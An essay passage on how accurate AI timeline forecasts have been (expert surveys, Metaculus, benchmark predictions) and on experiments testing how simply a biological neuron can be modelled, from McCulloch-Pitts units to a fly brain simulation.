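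To compare the 95 forecasts, Armstrong turned each into a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and where someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. The midpoint rule can give odd results. For example, it would turn McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" into 2229.

The predicted dates varied widely. Excluding the few after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues give a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Some of that spread comes from the forecasters having written in different decades, but gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The time between making a prediction and the predicted date varied less. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of the 62 experts and 13 of the 33 non-experts in the slightly narrower range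 of 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

One popular explanation for forecasts that put AI about 20 years off is that the date is near enough to make the work sound important and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Another explanation, that people predict AI just in time to save them from dying, fits the data poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 forecasters, and only 12 of them put AI within five years of their own expected death.

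Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not detectably improve these forecasts. They had expected this because research on expert judgement finds that experts do badly on one-off questions where they get no feedback. The conclusion is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. With 62 experts and 33 others, a real difference of several years could easily go unnoticed. The two groups also aren't independent, because journalists and amateurs who write about AI may well get their dates from researchers.

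AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later went through the same list. It removed duplicates, survey results that the compilers had entered as single predictions, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. After a few additions, the list had 65 forecasts. AI Impacts also interpreted the statements differently in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean nearly the same thing, but a midpoint rule can place their forecasts 50 years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the first year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. The median was 2037, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method.

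In the cleaned list, experts differ a good deal from each other. Among people writing since 2000, the median forecast was 2033 for researchers who work specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, although these groups had only 13 and 16 members. People who think AGI is close are presumably more likely to make it their career, so the earlier date may reflect who enters the field more than what they learn there.

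Six predictions from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, this would happen 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). After that, the typical wait hardly changed with the date of the forecast. The common belief that AI forecasters have always been absurdly optimistic therefore relies heavily on a few early forecasts. Most later forecasts may still turn out to be too early, too late or about right.

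People who volunteer a date in public tend to give an earlier one than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts estimates the difference at roughly a decade. It compared seven surveys with public statements. One survey's median was 23 years later than the statements, another's was two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. The overall difference fits the suspicion that optimists are more likely to publish a date.

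The three groups that Muehlhauser identified account for 46 of the 65 forecasts. Five are by the first AI scientists, 18 are by futurists who knew each other through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 come from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but his total leaves room for only 19.) The 18 futurists had discussed the subject with each other for years, so their forecasts are not independent. One of them also co-founded the institute that commissioned the search, so the compilers may have looked hardest in the places they already knew.

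### Two wordings of nearly the same question

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. The surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

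| Year of survey | 50% chance of machines doing all tasks | 50% chance of machines doing all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the answers about tasks, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years, with the largest change between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. If people always said "about twenty years", the wait would have stayed roughly the same. The latest figure does, however, fall within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular.

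The gap between the columns is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. A later date makes sense only if combining the tasks into a job is a further sub-problem, which the first question doesn't mention.

One explanation is that people asked about "all tasks" don't go through the tasks, but picture something like a very capable computer and give a date for that. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the question about all occupations comes after a series of questions about particular occupations. Respondents have therefore just been thinking about specific jobs, and are more likely to remember the one that looks hardest to automate. On this explanation, researchers who give the earlier date overlook difficulties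 that they would recognise if reminded.

Forgotten sub-problems can explain a gap this large only if respondents have in mind at least one that they consider far harder than the rest. If sub-problems are independent and each has an even chance of being solved within ten years, as in the earlier example, a wait of 18 years, from 2024 to 2042, corresponds to two of them, and a wait of 74 years, to 2098, corresponds to about 117. The word "occupation" would not bring another 115 sub-problems to mind. A single extra one would be enough if researchers had only an even chance of solving it within about 73 years.

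Respondents may not have a specific obstacle in mind. Someone who has just given late dates for several occupations may feel that "all of them" should come later still. AI Impacts also put the two questions to different participants, so the gap is between groups and doesn't show that any one person held both views. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian news site, says the researchers behind the 2024 round were unsure of the cause but thought the different definitions and framing might account for part of it.

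Alexander suspects that many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. He found a similar problem with a much easier question in the 2016 survey. Researchers answered 2020 when asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images in a particular way, but they also answered 50% when asked for the chance that AI could do it by 2026.

Whatever its cause, the gap between 2042 and 2098 is a reason to doubt that experts reached the earlier date by adding up the remaining work. If they had, a change of wording shouldn't have moved the date by half a century. The later date isn't necessarily the better forecast, because prompting people to think of particular obstacles can also make them count some that engineers will find a way around. The experiments on breaking questions into parts are a separate body of evidence.

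The 2024 figures also have ordinary weaknesses. The organisers e-mailed 19,874 researchers in December 2024, and about 10% replied. After the organisers removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the organisers drew their list. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

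### Current medians

Newer figures come from smaller or self-selected groups. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that it happens, the median superforecaster said 2047, slightly earlier than the median expert's 2050. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions.)

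Metaculus users expect their milestones much sooner. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general" AI, from about 1,900. Much of the difference comes from how the milestones are defined. Alexander describes the weaker one as a system that can pass the SAT, an American university entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The stronger one has to answer expert questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both have to pass a Turing test, which requires passing for human in conversation. A forecaster could expect all this in 2032 and still think that a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly every desk job is decades away.

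Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Half of its 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. When AI Impacts asked published researchers about nearly the same definition in December 2024, the corresponding year was 2042. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, and three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

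### Forecasts whose date has passed

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge these in random order. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years.

The nine volunteers made 531 assessments. They judged the statement true or weakly true in 42% of them (27% true, 15% weakly true), weakly false in 14%, and false in 32%, and couldn't classify the rest. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions (94%) as correct, and later 127 of 147 (86%). A separate group of volunteers, who worked without random ordering or blinding, judged more harshly than the nine, rating 57% false or weakly false.

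Progress was therefore slower than Kurzweil forecast on close to half the assessments, although the scores don't show by how many years. The method could hardly have shown that he was too cautious, because the volunteers would have marked a prediction about a device for 2009 true even if the device was already common in 2003. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for claims this specific and supported his practice of extrapolating trends in computing. They had much less confidence in his judgement of his own record.

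The AI Impacts surveys also asked when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, and Alexander compared the answers with events up to 2023. The 2016 respondents did well. Their median date was too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The only outcome outside their 90% range was AI's failure to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then.

The 2022 respondents did far worse on the same list. Nine milestones arrived earlier than their median date and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened before the survey, including an AI's 2019 win against professional poker players, which the 2022 group expected in 2027. Seeing old achievements on the list may have confused respondents, but ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey, and the median forecasts for those had been four to ten years.

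Alexander thinks both groups gave a few years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for tasks of medium difficulty and around fifty for tasks that sounded very hard. Over the six years between surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same wait. In 2016, a wait of about six years for a medium-sounding task happened to be right. If that is what happened, the 2016 group's success is little evidence of how well they understood the remaining obstacles.

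According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics advanced more slowly than the 2016 group expected, while language and programming advanced faster. Forecasters in the 1950s had treated language as easy. Their successors learned that it was hard, and kept expecting it to be hard after AI had begun to make progress on it. Mathematics may be a more extreme case. The 2016 group's median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top journal was 2066, and the 2022 group's was 2037. If the proofs that AI companies announced in 2026 hold up, the 2016 group's date was forty years too late and the 2022 group's about eleven.

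### Test scores and tournaments

Forecasts of benchmark scores allow a more exact comparison. Some rows in the table come from a 2021 contest in which the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had superforecasters at the company Hypermind predict scores for June 2022. The other rows come from the AI Digest survey. The last column shows the actual gain divided by the gain forecasters expected, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

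| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *For June 2022* | | | | |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44% | 57% | 68% | 1.8 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 7% | 13% | 50% | 7.2 |
| *For the end of 2025* | | | | |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
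| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The MATH forecast is by far the worst of these. The superforecasters thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. They had some reason for caution, because "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, reported that scores were rising very slowly as models grew and said that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just more scale. That obstacle lasted less than eighteen months, so anyone who inferred a long delay from it was wrong.

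Forecasters seem to have learned from the experience. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made new predictions for the following July, and the two outcomes fell near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. By 2025 the AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks but further off on things that benchmarks don't measure. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

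An outdated starting figure explains some of the revenue error. The survey listed the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on data for August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. However, many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents expected AI to transform the world within a few years, yet they underestimated how fast revenue from it would grow.

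The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, covered a broader mix of topics. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each outcome fell within the site's forecast distribution and found no overall bias in either direction. However, benchmark scores had risen faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly. Economic measures were also slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain the difference. His test shows the direction of the errors but not their size in points or years.

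Prieto doubts that all of these questions are informative about AI. Several of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts' accuracy was poor in any case. A forecast that spreads its bets evenly over the possible range scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.7, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Forecasts were no less accurate on questions that took about two years to resolve than on those that took less than one. When the crowd overestimated progress, it was often badly wrong, with the outcome falling below the bottom tenth of its range.

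The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI and other fields to debate long-term risks. According to Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt judged that the machine learning researchers did reasonably well at forecasting results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, while the superforecasters again expected too little progress. Both groups thought the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million.

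That question is still open, but the forecast looks far too low. At the end of 2025, a run costing $180 million would have cost about 0.6% of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A reader who looked up the tournament's full report commented that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. If so, talking to people with better general track records made their forecast worse.

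The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, has since found signs of the same error in its newer panel. It wrote in a 2026 report on the future of AI research that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, whereas the pioneers expected human-level AI far too soon. The two records are compatible because a date for human-level AI also depends on work that benchmarks leave out. The AI Digest survey gives some direct evidence that these judgements are separate. Epoch found that respondents who expected machines to do all tasks by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

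Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks show about the distance to AGI, and correctly predicting next year's scores doesn't settle that.

### What the collections don't record

None of these collections or surveys records which difficulties each forecaster assumed away, so they can't show that these assumptions caused the errors. A forecaster who listed every difficulty correctly could still have predicted too early a date, for example by expecting more funding than the field received.

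Armstrong and Sotala come closest to examining forecasts that treat hard problems as solved. They sort predictions by the kind of argument behind them, such as a causal model, an extrapolated trend or the forecaster's authority alone. They also describe a type of forecast they call "Moore's law hence AI", in which human-level AI arrives when computers reach some level of power, often one based on estimates of the brain's. This argument works only if no new ideas are needed, and they say that forecasters often don't show this. But they don't say how often, and they don't compare these forecasts with ones that did.

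The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said reaching AGI would take a fundamental discovery.

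Those percentages correspond to 68 people who thought AGI was here or at most five years away, and 54 who thought a discovery was necessary. With only 103 respondents, at least 19 must belong to both groups. Assuming none of them thought AGI already existed but still required a future discovery, they expected both the discovery and AGI within five years. They may have good reasons, but Cybernews didn't ask what the discovery was or why it should come so soon. The poll was also small and conducted online.

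Written explanations, where forecasters supply them, are more useful because they can reveal mistakes that a table of forecasts and outcomes would not. A few dozen of the AI Digest's 421 respondents gave them, and Epoch read them to find out what had gone wrong. On Cybench, some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and many thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because they would attract scrutiny. The second mistake was unrelated to the tasks' difficulty.

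Another question in the survey clearly shows the opposite error. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. A model could qualify as "high" by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving much better assistance to someone with only basic training.

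Many respondents argued that models would struggle to come up with anything truly new. As far as Epoch knows, they were right, but OpenAI's criteria didn't require novelty. Helping people with basic training was enough. These respondents had identified a hard problem but wrongly assumed that models had to solve it. Epoch could see this only because the respondents had written down their reasons.

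## Experiments on how simple a neuron is

Surveys don't show which difficulties a forecaster assumed away, but researchers can test in the laboratory the common assumption that a nerve cell is close to an on/off switch. Dreyfus called this the biological assumption, and it still matters for estimates of the brain's computing power based on its number of cells. Researchers have tested it by looking for the smallest artificial network that can imitate a single cell, and by building a model of a whole insect brain out of very simple cells.

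### The McCulloch-Pitts unit

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described the nervous system as a network of logical units. In the form people use today, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

Each input x is 0 or 1. A positive weight makes the unit more likely to fire, and a negative weight makes it less likely. A unit with two inputs and both weights set to 1 fires if at least one input is 1 when θ is 1, and only if both inputs are 1 when θ is 2.

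No single unit can compute exclusive or (XOR), which means "one or the other but not both". This is the limit that came up with the perceptron. Each input alone would have to reach the threshold while the two together fell short of it, which is impossible when the threshold is above zero.

Two layers are enough to compute "one but not both". In the first layer, unit A computes "one or both" and unit B computes "both". The output unit weights A by 1 and B by −1, and has a threshold of 1.

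| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of their units can compute every logical function. So even if a real neuron can compute XOR by itself, a machine built from simple units can compute it too, but it needs more of them.

The model leaves out a lot of biology. It has no timing, whereas a real cell responds more strongly to two inputs that arrive together than to the same inputs 50 milliseconds apart. It has no dendrites, the branching fibres on which a cell receives most of its inputs, so it can't represent how neighbouring inputs affect each other. It omits chemicals that change how whole groups of cells respond, sometimes for minutes. Its weights are fixed, so it doesn't capture how real connections strengthen and weaken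 with use. Cells may also learn by changing parts of themselves other than their connections, though neuroscientists still debate how much.

### Models between the switch and the cell

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard model of how a nerve cell fires in 1952, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. It treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit. The voltage *V* across the membrane changes according to

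C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L),

where *I* is the incoming current, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the other three terms are currents of sodium, potassium and general leakage. Each *g* is the greatest ease with which that current can flow, and each *E* is the voltage at which it stops. The quantities *m*, *h* and *n* describe how far the channels for sodium and potassium are open, and each has an equation of its own. Nobody has to tell this model when to fire. As the voltage rises, sodium channels open and push it up further, and then potassium channels open and bring it back down.

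These equations describe one patch of membrane. To represent a whole cell, modellers divide its branches into hundreds of short compartments, give each a similar set of equations, and connect them. Computers can run the resulting model, but it is slow and hard to interpret.

The integrate-and-fire model is much simpler. It has a single voltage, which incoming spikes raise or lower. Between spikes, the voltage drifts back to its resting level. When it reaches a threshold, the cell fires and the voltage resets. If the drift has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, about 37% of an input's effect remains 20 milliseconds later. This model adds timing to the McCulloch-Pitts unit, but it is still a point neuron because it sums all its inputs in one place.

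Whether any of these models is simple enough depends on the goal. Copying the cell means producing the same spikes at the same times. Copying the animal's behaviour is less demanding, because errors in individual cells don't matter if the muscles still receive the right signals. Building a machine as capable as the animal doesn't require copying either the cell or the behaviour.

### Copying the cell

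Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the mammalian forebrain. The simulated cell was modeled on one from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They activated dozens of synapses (the connections through which cells receive signals) across its branches and recorded how fast it fired. They could predict the rate with a simple formula that puts the input to each of the several dozen thin end branches through an S-shaped curve, adds up the results and applies a threshold.

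The cell therefore works like a small network with two layers, and its output depends on where inputs arrive. Suppose a branch's output is 0.1 when five of its synapses are active and 0.9 when ten are. Ten active synapses on one branch then contribute 0.9, while five on each of two branches contribute a total of 0.2. A point neuron with equal weights would respond identically to both.

A year later, an experiment on living tissue supported the two-stage account. In *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, Polsky, Mel and Schiller (2004) stimulated pairs of sites on the thin dendrites of rat neurons. Inputs close together on one branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs far apart or on different branches added up. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* extends the account to simulated basket cells, which inhibit other neurons, so the account may not be specific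 to pyramidal cells. But Poirazi and colleagues cautioned that the two-layer network is a useful summary only if the brain's signals consist of average firing rates. If the exact timing of spikes matters, a model can get the rate right and still miss most of what the cell is communicating.

Human neurons may respond in a way that even the S-shaped curve doesn't capture. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported a new kind of calcium-driven electrical spike in the dendrites of human cortical cells. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, these spikes are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them, and stronger input makes them smaller. XOR requires this kind of response, in which one active input triggers a large spike and two together dampen it. The proof that a single unit can't compute XOR doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to units that fire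 whenever their total input is above some threshold.

The recordings established the unusual spikes, but the XOR computation was shown in a computer model of the cell. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes how the model's dendrite responded to either of two input pathways but not to both, while the cell body computed something closer to an ordinary "one or both". *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, a later modelling study, found that the effect depends on calcium channels and on the timing of inputs. Without the channels, the simulated dendrite's response grew with extra input until it levelled off. So human dendrites probably can compute XOR under the right conditions, but these studies don't show that people's brains do so.

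Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) set a stricter standard in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* by asking how large an artificial network has to be to predict a cell's spikes to the millisecond. For an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, a single artificial unit that received the previous 80 milliseconds of input was enough. They scored the fit by the chance that the network would rate a random moment when the cell fired above a random moment when it didn't. The single unit scored 0.997, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

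The next experiment used a simulated pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat's cortex, with up to 12 kinds of ion channel in each compartment of its dendrites. One unit was far from enough to match it, but a network of seven layers with 128 channels each worked, scoring 0.991. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

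Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, NMDA. These receptors let current through only when the membrane around them is already partly active, so the effect of one input depends on its neighbours. Their current also fades slowly, over about 70 milliseconds in the simulation, compared with 3 for AMPA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA current, a far smaller network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, copied the cell just as well, though even this network is much more complex than a switch.

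These scores are less impressive than they look, because a neuron is silent most of the time. The integrate-and-fire cell fired about 2.1 times a second. At the setting the experimenters chose, their network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of silent milliseconds. That is about two false spikes a second, or nearly one for every real spike. Many of these were probably near misses, since the predicted spikes clustered within about 10 milliseconds of the real ones.

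The result spread as a rule of thumb for converting brain cells into artificial ones. Beniaguev and colleagues' own institute, ELSC, put one cortical neuron at about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons in *In the Spotlight*, which matches the number of units in five to seven layers of 128. There are several reasons not to rely on that number. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller network, and they tried only two kinds of network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their fit was already close to its best with four layers. The artificial units also take input from a stretch of time, which a McCulloch-Pitts unit doesn't.

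Learning complicates the conversion further. Training can change all of the imitating network's roughly 9.2 million parameters. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that only the network's first layer corresponds to a part of the cell that can learn, the synapses, while the deeper layers represent the cell's fixed shape and chemistry. If so, replacing one cell with 900 trainable units gives the machine far more parameters to adjust during learning than the cell had.

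### How the estimate shrank

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the deep network was large because it had no memory and had to recompute the cell's state from recent inputs at every step. They built a model that keeps a small set of memory values, each fading at its own rate. A value with a time constant of 25 milliseconds, for example, keeps about 96% of itself from one millisecond to the next. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer combines the new inputs with the old memory values to update the memory.

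In the most compact version, the model first adds up neighbouring inputs into 45 branches, roughly as a real dendrite does. The researchers trained the model, a general-purpose network with memory and an ordinary point neuron on the simulated cell that Beniaguev and colleagues had used.

| Model of the same simulated cell | Parameters | Score for predicting spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
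| Branching memory model, smallest | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Branching memory model, standard | 8,104 | 0.992 |
| General-purpose network with memory | about 266,000 | 0.991 |
| Seven-layer network | about 9.2 million | 0.991 |

The smallest version that worked has about four times as many parameters as the point neuron and about 1/1,700 as many as the seven-layer network. More than half of its parameters are the weights of 2,925 synapses (65 on each of 45 branches), and a point neuron needs synaptic weights too. So most of the seven-layer network's millions of parameters reflected its design more than the complexity of the cell.

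The simplification has limits. Spieler and colleagues found that the model needed 10 to 20 memory values to predict accurately, while most simple neuron models have one or two. Performance also fell when they ignored the cell's real layout in assigning inputs to branches, and when they removed the hidden layer. The point neuron may deserve a slightly better score than it got. Its fitted version seems never to have reached its firing threshold, which suggests that the model was poorly trained as well as too simple.

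Parameter count and computation can also fall by different factors. Adding the branches cut the memory model's parameters to less than a sixth, but the arithmetic it needed only to about a third, from about 55 million operations per sample to 18 million.

Nearly all of these studies copied a simulated cell, and a simulation contains only what its makers knew to put in. The simulation behind the table omits chemical modulation and synaptic learning. Spieler and colleagues also point out that a biological neuron doesn't need to predict another neuron's output. A cell can be hard to imitate even if its complexity does nothing useful. The physics inside a transistor is complicated too, but an engineer designing a computer can treat the transistor as a switch because the details don't affect the rest of the machine. ELSC leaves the question of how much of a neuron's complexity the brain uses to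 future work.

### Copying the animal's behaviour

Researchers can use the fruit fly to test whether the details of a neuron matter to the rest of the brain. They have mapped the central brain of an adult fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned that map into a working model of 127,400 point neurons, which are identical except for their connections and whether they excite or inhibit.

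Each cell follows the integrate-and-fire equation

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,

where *v* is the voltage, *g* is the input from other cells, V_rest is −52 millivolts and *T* is 20 milliseconds. The cell fires at −45 millivolts. When another cell fires, *g* jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two and then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. On these numbers, a resting cell needs about 160 excitatory synapses to be active at the same moment before it fires. Shiu and colleagues took every value from earlier work except the 0.275, which was the only one they were free to choose. They didn't train the model on anything.

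When the sugar-sensing neurons were activated, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, fired in every simulation. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. The response therefore depended on the network's wiring, not just on its being made of point neurons.

The model also predicted things nobody had known. It predicted that a group of taste neurons that responds to low levels of salt would suppress feeding, though not enough to override very strong sugar. Researchers had thought these neurons helped attract flies to food. Both predictions held when the experimenters used light to switch the neurons on in living flies. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate a certain cell and that another group would not, even though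 both connect to it directly.

The model got 91% of the 164 predictions the team could test right, but many easy cases raise that figure. For 106 types of cell, the team predicted whether activating that type would make the fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them (95%), but only 14 types had any effect, so always answering "no" would have been right about 92 (87%). On the remaining tests, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still a strong result for a model that ignores the shape of every neuron.

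The model's errors suggest what it leaves out. Every cell in the model is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory cell alone has no effect. The model therefore missed the role of a cell type called Phantom, which inhibits other neurons and makes real flies extend their proboscis, perhaps by silencing a second inhibitor. It also failed on a type called Usnea, which Shiu and colleagues suspected works through neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model lacks. When they disabled a gene that cells need to make these messengers, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

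The test covered two short, fairly automatic behaviours, and the model made mostly yes-or-no predictions about them. The team doesn't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Its connections never change, so it can't learn, whereas a living fly can learn to avoid a smell. Point neurons are therefore good enough to trace how a taste leads to a movement in a fly, but nobody has shown that they are good enough for everything the fly does.

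The difficulty of simulating the roundworm *C. elegans* is a reason not to assume that the rest will follow easily. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a forecaster extrapolating from the fly by neuron count would have expected it to be easy. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm set out in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, but the simulation is still unfinished. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings which show that the wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system, partly because its cells also send chemical signals outside their synapses. Most of the worm's neurons are also thought to work without the sharp spikes that an integrate-and-fire model produces.

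### Building something equally capable

Artificial neural networks consist mostly of units only slightly more complex than the model neurons of 1943. A typical unit computes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it, so it is a point neuron without any timing. Many current networks also multiply some of their signals together, but nothing in them resembles an NMDA receptor or a calcium spike. These networks can recognise objects, translate and write software, so simple units are enough for those abilities.

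This success shows nothing about whether a simple unit can copy a cell, because nobody compared the network with one. It also doesn't show that simple units can copy an animal's behaviour. The network learned its task from a different kind of data and through a training method that most neuroscientists don't think the brain uses. Two systems can give the same answers by different means, as a calculator and a schoolchild do when they multiply.

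Hearing is a partial exception. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained only to recognise speech could be used to predict spike counts in the hearing areas of squirrel monkeys' brains, over periods as short as 20 milliseconds. At some recording sites, they explained nearly all the activity that any model could have explained. An artificial network can therefore learn to detect some of the same features of sound as a brain. But this similarity is in what groups of cells respond to, and it doesn't show what happens inside each cell.

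The single-neuron studies support the view that simple units can match complicated ones. Beniaguev and colleagues showed that a network of simple units can do what their simulated cell does, so a machine could have the cell's abilities without biological parts if it had enough simple parts, or slightly better ones. A complicated neuron therefore means that a machine needs more parts or better ones. It would be an obstacle in principle only if living cells do something that the simulations omit and that no practical number of simple units could replace. None of these experiments found such a thing.

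It isn't clear that richer units help, either. Spieler and colleagues tried a single, larger version of their neuron on standard tests of finding patterns in long sequences. In the hardest test, the model receives an image one pixel at a time, about 16,000 in all, and has to decide whether a path connects two dots. Their neuron was right 77% of the time, while a standard transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, failed to learn the task. But two networks that were designed for long sequences and don't imitate neurons, with many layers and about six times as many parameters, scored 88% and 98%. Spieler and colleagues think layers of their own units might do as well, but they didn't test this.

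How much these experiments matter to a forecast depends on how the forecaster reached the date. Someone who extrapolates from what AI systems can already do doesn't need a view of the neuron. Someone in the 1960s who took Shannon's point that the brain had not been described to mean that AI had to wait for neuroscience would have predicted too late a date, because machine translation and object recognition arrived without a full account of even one cortical cell.

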